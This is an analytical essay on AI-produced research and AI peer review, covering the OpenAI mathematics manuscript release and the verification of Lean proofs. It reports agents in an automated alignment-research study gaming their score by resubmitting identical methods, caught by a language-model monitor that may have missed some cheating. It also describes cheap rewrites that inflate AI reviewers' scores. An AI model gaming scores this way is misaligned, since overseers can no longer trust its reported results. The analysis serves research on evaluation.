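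### Raising a score by rewriting the paper

The AAAI reviews contained comments but no verdicts. When AI reviewers do give scores, authors can raise them without improving the research. Science News covered the problem for a wider audience in July 2026 (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). Two studies show that raising scores takes little effort.

Baumann and colleagues took 60 papers submitted to ICLR, the AI conference whose reviews ReviewRL learned from. They had a language model rewrite each paper using its full text and an AI review of it. Nobody ran a new experiment or checked the new text. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models.

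Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Some edits also added interpretations that the results didn't support, and a careful referee should have lowered the score for those.

Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract and got larger effects. The strongest version of the attack raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and it worked without knowing which model would review the paper. It succeeded about 38% of the time overall and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because a paper with an unusually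 harsh first review will tend to get a kinder second one even if its text doesn't change.

The rewritten abstracts also raised the scores for soundness. A better abstract can make a paper clearer without making the study any sounder. Rewriting the vaccination paper's abstract, for example, would not change the fact that Clinic A opened on Saturdays. The reviewers let presentation influence a judgment that should have rested on the methods and data.

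Human referees also respond to good writing, and neither result shows that they would have resisted these changes. But human referees differ from one another in their weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. A rewrite that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy. Baumann and colleagues found that such rewrites often work on other companies' models too, though GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did when a GPT model had rewritten the paper.

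For the original 60 papers, GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human referees gave 4.3. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15, but AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. Adding more AI reviewers therefore gives an editor much less new information than adding more people. The AI reviews were also repetitive. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

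In a larger comparison, Baumann and colleagues used a detector that flagged 21% of ICLR's 75,800 actual reviews as AI-generated. Among the 8,015 papers that had received both human and AI reviews, the average human score was higher for an accepted paper than for a rejected one 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71% of the time. This gap somewhat exaggerates the difference in skill, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The scores also influenced the acceptance decisions, so the comparison partly reflects which reviews the conference organizers trusted.

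### Producing research toward a fixed score

Some of the best results in producing research come from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to fix faults in a model's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and began again.

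The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

improvement = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 20% on another would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, while one that achieved 50% on both would score 50%. A method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

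The best methods scored between 26%, for flattery, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten faults, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, agents that optimized for only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalize, so the success depended partly on people choosing a good set of benchmarks.

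For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents overtook the human ideas after 6.4 hours on average.

The contest was uneven, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and learned from each score. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The results on the unseen benchmark show that the methods worked, but they don't show that agents have better ideas than researchers who can run experiments.

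The same study compared research directions chosen by people with those chosen by models. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human researcher's idea and had to try it properly before moving on. In another 30, they chose their own starting point. The two sets of runs did about equally well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take this as a sign that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

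That conclusion applies only to the choice of method, because people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, getting scores quickly let the agents make up for a poor starting point, here by making around 150 attempts. The agents varied their ideas less than those figures might suggest. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, taken from an earlier paper.

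Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving the method. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the monitor was itself a language model and may have missed other cheating.

Some tests in mathematics use problems with no known answers and check solutions more strictly. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems selected from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%).

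Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, chose Lean because checking proofs in ordinary language takes so much labour. The low score shows that a reliable check doesn't make research easy to produce. It is weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole, because Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty and because OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026.

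### When nobody supplies the score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues replaced the fixed benchmark with research questions from two AI projects whose results weren't yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both of the agents' results.

Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The original authors knew the subject better than anyone else, but they had already answered the question themselves and may have been hard to satisfy with a different answer. Even so, the agents' engineering worked, while their research didn't persuade the people best placed to assess it.

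The main agents in these case studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used. Baig and colleagues also tested it on TASTE, where it did no better than guessing. One model therefore produced strong results when people supplied the problem and the score, failed to satisfy experts on open-ended questions, and couldn't reliably tell which proposals researchers preferred.

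These results fit the checkability view better than they fit a general lead for production. Opus 4.8 did well on checkable production and badly on two kinds of work that are hard to check, one in production and one in reviewing. In MathArena's search and the AAAI trial, other systems had considerable success at checkable reviewing. The results are also compatible with the weaker version of the production-first argument, which concerns research on problems that people have chosen.

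Choosing the better of two proposals was not one of the easier tasks for current models, which counts against the claim that recognizing good research is generally easier than producing it. The claim might still hold for errors, where reviewers confirm flaws that authors missed.

### Why the results have no common scale

None of these studies can show whether a system is *better* at producing than at reviewing, because their numbers count different things.

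| Study | Ability | What the number counts | Score without any skill | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Reviewing | Choices that match a researcher's | 50% | About 77% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Reviewing | Planted flaws that a review mentions | 0% if it mentions nothing, 100% if it objects to everything | None on the same flaws |
| Proofs and Prompts | Reviewing | Papers with a confirmed major error | 0% | None |
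| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Producing | Possible improvement achieved | About 0% | Untested ideas, which scored lower |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Producing | Open problems solved | 0% | Nobody had solved them |

These percentages are not directly comparable. A score of 60% on TASTE is barely better than guessing, while achieving 60% of the possible improvement on a safety benchmark is substantial. MathArena's percentage depends on how careful the authors were as well as how good the model is, since even a perfect reviewer would report major errors in 0% of flawless papers.

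The difficulty of each test also depends on what its designers chose to include. Baig and colleagues removed the close calls, so a good judge could score higher, while Bloom picked hard problems, which lowered the score a good mathematician could reach. A different selection could have made the same models look better or worse at producing research relative to reviewing it.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of AI reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods, which include having people rate the reviews, comparing them with existing reviews, having a language model grade them, and scoring particular aspects separately. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. The AAAI reviews pleased most of the authors who responded, but AI scores for ICLR papers had little relation to those of human referees.

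### A test that would supply one

The simplest way to compare skill at producing research with skill at reviewing it is to rank each against other people's. A researcher who writes better papers than 70% of her colleagues and better reviews than 40% of them is relatively stronger at producing. The same comparison would work for an AI system, as long as it and the researchers did both jobs on the same material.

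Suppose 40 machine-learning researchers each bring a question whose answer they have found but not published. Each then spends two weeks on somebody else's question and writes a short paper. An AI system answers all 40 questions, with the same computing budget for each. The organizers remove the names from the papers, plant a flaw in some, and hand out the papers for review. Each researcher reviews ten papers on questions she hasn't worked on, and the AI system reviews every paper. Each review must list specific flaws and give the probability that the paper's main claim is true.

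A separate team then spends much longer on every paper than any reviewer could. It reruns the experiments, repeats them on new data and decides which claims hold up. Its findings are used to check the reviews, including whether the problems they report are false alarms. The findings also help grade the papers, because a paper whose main claim is false shouldn't rank highly, however well it reads.

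Each system would receive two percentiles, one for its papers and one for its reviews. If its papers ranked above those of 70% of the researchers and its reviews above those of 40%, it would be better at producing research than at reviewing it, relative to those researchers. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the difference was growing. The organizers should report results for human-written and AI-written papers separately, since a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, and Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that it may also favour its own style.

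Importance would still be the hardest part to assess, because the checking team could establish within months whether a claim was true, but not whether it mattered. The organizers could have researchers compare the papers and discuss their disagreements, as Baig and colleagues did, and then reassess the papers after several years. Until then, the importance scores would measure agreement with current opinion.

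An experiment at the 2026 NeurIPS conference covers part of this design. As Baumann and colleagues describe it, the organizers randomly assign referees to work without AI, use it freely or use it in a structured way. Senior committee members then judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. The results will show whether AI helps people write reviews that other experts like, but not whether the reviews are right, because nobody reruns the papers' experiments.

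Percentiles also have a weakness, because human reviewing is a low standard. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of an earlier NeurIPS conference in which referees' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with later citations. A system could beat 90% of referees and still be too unreliable to use alone. The test should therefore also report what share of the papers a reviewer approved turned out to be sound. If 30% of the approved papers failed when the checking team reran the experiments, people would still have to check every paper themselves.

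## Whether research output already exceeds the capacity to check it

Research output exceeds the capacity to check it when papers arrive faster than reviewers can judge them. How well AI reviews papers doesn't determine whether this happens, because journals may not trust its verdicts and human reviewers may keep up without its help. The largest test so far came in October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts on a single day.

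### The October 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub. An unreleased internal model produced nearly all of the work. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 "families". A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so there are fewer discoveries than manuscripts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One family contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another contains the claim that multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes at most about n^2.25 steps. The previous record was about n^2.37.

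OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. OpenAI told Scientific American that it produced nearly every paper with a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

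The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but that isn't the model's success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, and no one outside it knows how often the model produced a convincing but incorrect proof.

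On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the error to an argument in one of them. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the share with problems could be much larger because this counts only those noticed almost immediately.

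OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, it could have caught the mistake by waiting a day before publishing.

The company calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished articles. It told Retraction Watch that it had released about half of the results without full verification. It has promised to publish corrections as new versions, keep the old versions public, withdraw anything it can't fix, and pay for workshops where mathematicians can study the results.

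OpenAI consulted a panel of nine mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI gave the average amount of computing and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but withheld the model's name, the prompts and the computing used on each problem. The panel hasn't endorsed the findings.

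### What a Lean proof settles

Some of the release came with proofs in Lean, which referees don't have to check line by line. At publication, 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%) had Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Infobae reports 42% of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI added proofs later or because the two counts use different definitions of a result.

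A result can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove it. For *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), an AI read 38 of the most prominent families and recorded what each contained. Nineteen had a label showing that Lean covered the headline result, and in five others Lean covered only a companion result. The Lean code for one family, which concerns the claim that a flowing liquid can carry out any computation, proves some of the lemmas but not the main theorem. OpenAI's catalogue lists the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked", and Xie didn't run any of them.

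When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is true unless the checking program has a bug. Running several independent checkers makes a bug very unlikely to matter. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. His proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person 16 years to read at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers the day after its release.

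Checking the logic of formal proofs has kept up with producing them, even when the proofs are extremely long. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours in September to solve a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, on whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Formalizing and verifying the proof took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

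People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, and they often get this wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In 7 other cases, the translation was faithful but the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A public collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections. A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to check, because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians have long known exactly what it means.

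Lean also doesn't check the proof in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and suppose someone wants to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. That is true, but the proof they gave a model was wrong. It factored the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean code. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a valid formal proof, and the written proof is as wrong as before.

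Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code. One step in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. But a mathematician who reads the paper to learn how the proof works may be reading an argument nobody has verified.

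This matters more because the papers are hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the release but couldn't understand the paper about it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he read were better at citing other people's work.

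The Riemann proof shows that a proof can be checked without being fully understood. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, his colleagues used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished rechecking it the next day. Rubinstein was also writing an account that people could read, with help from three companies' AI systems. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the account had reached 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several steps.

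Finally, a valid proof may not matter much. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Another proof checker verified it within a day. But the counterexample applies only in three or more dimensions, and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. A journal editor would need to know that, and she couldn't learn it by checking the counterexample.

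### What had held up by the end of November

Seven weeks after the release, the three manuscripts withdrawn on the first day were still the only ones known to have failed completely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) that the model must be fairly good at verifying its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had done so. He adds that the published reasoning summaries show the model spending much of its effort on checking. If he is right, the release is evidence that AI's ability to check proofs has improved along with its ability to write them.

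He was writing within days, however, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. Liu, who works on AI for mathematics at Stanford, reports a less reassuring result. His group built OSVerify, a checker in which one agent flags possible errors and another tries to confirm them. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the group gave it. A mistake in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false, and some are easy to repair. If only three-quarters of OpenAI's preprints contained a mistake, 11 chosen at random would all have one about 4% of the time. So the true share may well be higher, unless the group picked preprints that looked doubtful. Liu helped build the tool, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

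Both results are compatible with Sutherland's expectation that most of the proofs are right or fixable and that some contain serious errors, but they don't show which proofs have those errors. In November Liu was still writing that many of the results would be milestones "if correct". Lean proofs give good reason to believe the formal versions of some of them, but checking the rest depends on experts having time to read them.

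The structure of the manuscripts makes that reading harder. Xie describes three papers on a question in operator algebras that share one construction, so a single flaw could invalidate all three, as the sign error did. Another paper depends on about 1,700 lines of hand calculation and comes with no code to repeat it. Several rely on other recent preprints, including other OpenAI manuscripts, so a referee can't always approve a paper without also judging the ones it relies on.

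A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. At publication, 245 of the 372 problems had no Lean code. At three hours each, solving them took the equivalent of 735 hours of ChatGPT Pro, leaving out the failed attempts. Suppose a specialist needs three full weeks, or 120 hours, to check each solution properly. That comes to 29,400 hours, about 16 years of one person's working time. (The 120 hours is an assumption, and a 200-page proof could take much longer.)

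Mathematics as a whole has enough people to do sixteen years of work quickly. More than 8,000 mathematicians have signed an open letter criticizing how AI companies treat the field, and 245 of them could in principle finish in three weeks. But only a few people may know a given problem well enough to check its solution, and they have their own work to do. Nobody has to referee a manuscript that hasn't been submitted to a journal, and finding an error in one brings little credit.

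New claims also kept arriving. On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems and published the work on two. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory (part of the mathematics behind particle physics), while five physicists decided whether they believed it. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a stronger result on the Navier-Stokes problem with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu noted that nobody independent had checked it yet and that the numerical part of the proof was missing.

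Holding a proof back until a committee has read it avoids flooding the field but keeps outsiders from helping to check it. Anyone can help when hundreds of proofs are published at once, but nobody is responsible for checking them. At a meeting in London that October, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College, complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

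### What more papers do to a fixed filter

Journals and conferences filter papers imperfectly even when submissions are at normal levels. The harm from a surge in submissions depends on whether it brings more papers of the same quality or a higher share of bad ones.

Suppose reviewers accept 95% of sound papers and 40% of flawed ones. In a normal year they receive 1,000 papers, of which 900 are sound. They accept 855 sound papers and 40 flawed ones, so about 4.5% of the accepted papers are flawed. The next table shows what happens when 10,000 papers arrive instead.

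| Papers received | Share that are sound | Flawed papers that reviewers accept | Flawed papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 40% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 40% | 400 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 2,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 70% | 700 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 70% | 3,500 | 42% |

Ten times as many papers of the same quality lead to ten times as many published errors, but each accepted paper is no more likely to be flawed. If only half of the papers submitted are sound, that likelihood rises from 4.5% to 30%, even with equally careful reviewers. To bring it back down, reviewers would have to accept only about 4% of flawed papers instead of 40%, without rejecting any more of the sound ones.

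The last two rows assume that reviewers with ten times the work check each paper less carefully and accept 70% of flawed ones. Less careful review alone does less harm here than the drop in quality. With both, more than two in five published papers are flawed.

Lean almost never accepts a false step in a formal proof, however many proofs it has to check, so a large release with complete Lean proofs would be much less worrying than a smaller one without them. Lean would not catch errors in the formal statements, and someone would have to read each statement to find them.

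The example also shows why OpenAI's missing data matter. A referee who knew that 95% of the model's finished proofs were sound could reasonably treat a manuscript differently than if the figure were 50%. OpenAI could estimate this share by having experts check a random sample of all the model's claimed solutions, including those the company chose not to publish.

### Signs of strain elsewhere

Reviewers in other fields face some of the same pressure, though few of those fields have had a single event like OpenAI's release. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, observes that people are writing more papers, more of those papers involve AI, and their faults have become harder to spot on the surface. It adds that most mathematics written by models has neither a formal proof nor a construction that a program can test.

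AAAI's referees had to write at least two reviews per paper, which comes to a minimum of about 46,000, in addition to the AI reviews. The conference completed them, so it still had the capacity to produce reviews, but that doesn't show the reviews were careful. The AI-written reviews at ICLR suggest that some referees were saving time by having AI do the work.

Another response is to limit submissions. arXiv, the website where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before publication, has capped how many papers an individual can submit. A cap protects the people who screen papers, but it also delays good work along with bad. It does nothing about a large number of papers from many new authors, or from a company that posts its manuscripts elsewhere, as OpenAI did.

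Software offers some evidence that checking can keep up. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that code output had doubled while merge and revert rates stayed flat. Merging means accepting a change into a project, and reverting means undoing it later, usually because it caused a problem. If the extra code had been much worse, reviewers would probably have merged a smaller share of it or reverted more.

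The constant revert rate is only partly reassuring, because twice as many changes still means twice as many that somebody has to undo. Some faults, such as security holes or code that is hard to maintain, may not lead to a revert for years. Programmers also have automatic tests that reject many bad changes before anyone reads them, and referees have nothing comparable for most papers. The result therefore fits the view that AI can safely produce more where work is easy to check.

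### Whether training on verifiable rewards is the cause

A backlog of unreviewed papers would grow in much the same way whether AI had become better at research or only at writing. A chatbot doesn't need skill at solving problems to help someone write up an existing result faster. Output also rises when universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and when the number of researchers grows. The effect of RLVR is especially hard to detect at AI conferences, because a lot of money and many newcomers have entered the field for other reasons.

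These causes should leave different traces, and the next table sets out the present author's expectations.

| Cause | When output should rise | Where it should rise most | Papers per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with writing | Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 | Where writing takes up much of the work | Up |
| RLVR-trained problem solving | From 2025 | Mathematics and computing | Up |
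| Career incentives | When employers or funders change their rules | Where jobs depend on publication counts | Up |
| More authors | Gradually | Fields that attract newcomers | Flat |

Several of these can happen together, so a rise in submissions alone is very weak evidence about RLVR's effect. A sharp rise after 2025 in mathematics, with no similar rise in history or management, would be much stronger evidence.

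OpenAI's release avoids some of this confusion. The manuscripts exist because a model attempted thousands of problems, so better problem solving clearly contributed. But OpenAI hasn't said how it trained the model, and RLVR is only the most likely explanation for skill at such problems. Publishing everything on one day was also a business decision. With the same model, OpenAI could have released ten papers a week or waited until it had formalized them all. The Information Age article suggests that impressive mathematics may help the company before its planned stock market launch.

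The evidence points mostly against the other half of the causal claim, that papers pile up because AI can't review them. AAAI's trial and MathArena's search have shown that AI can review papers in bulk and find real errors. The AI audits of the *Annals* translations found mistakes that human reviewers had missed. OSVerify used a publicly available model to find errors that OpenAI's stronger internal model had overlooked, so OpenAI could have run a similar check before publishing but either chose not to or didn't think of it.

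How people use a model can matter as much as which model they use. In one case Liu describes, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a number theory paper in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested a fix. A backlog might shrink considerably without further training if journals and authors used better methods with the models they already have.

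Deciding whether to trust an AI reviewer's verdict is harder. The Information Age article describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. It may have caught in minutes an error that might take a specialist weeks to find, or it may have led anyone who believed it to dismiss an important theorem. An editor can't tell which without finding a specialist to read the proof, and specialists were already scarce.
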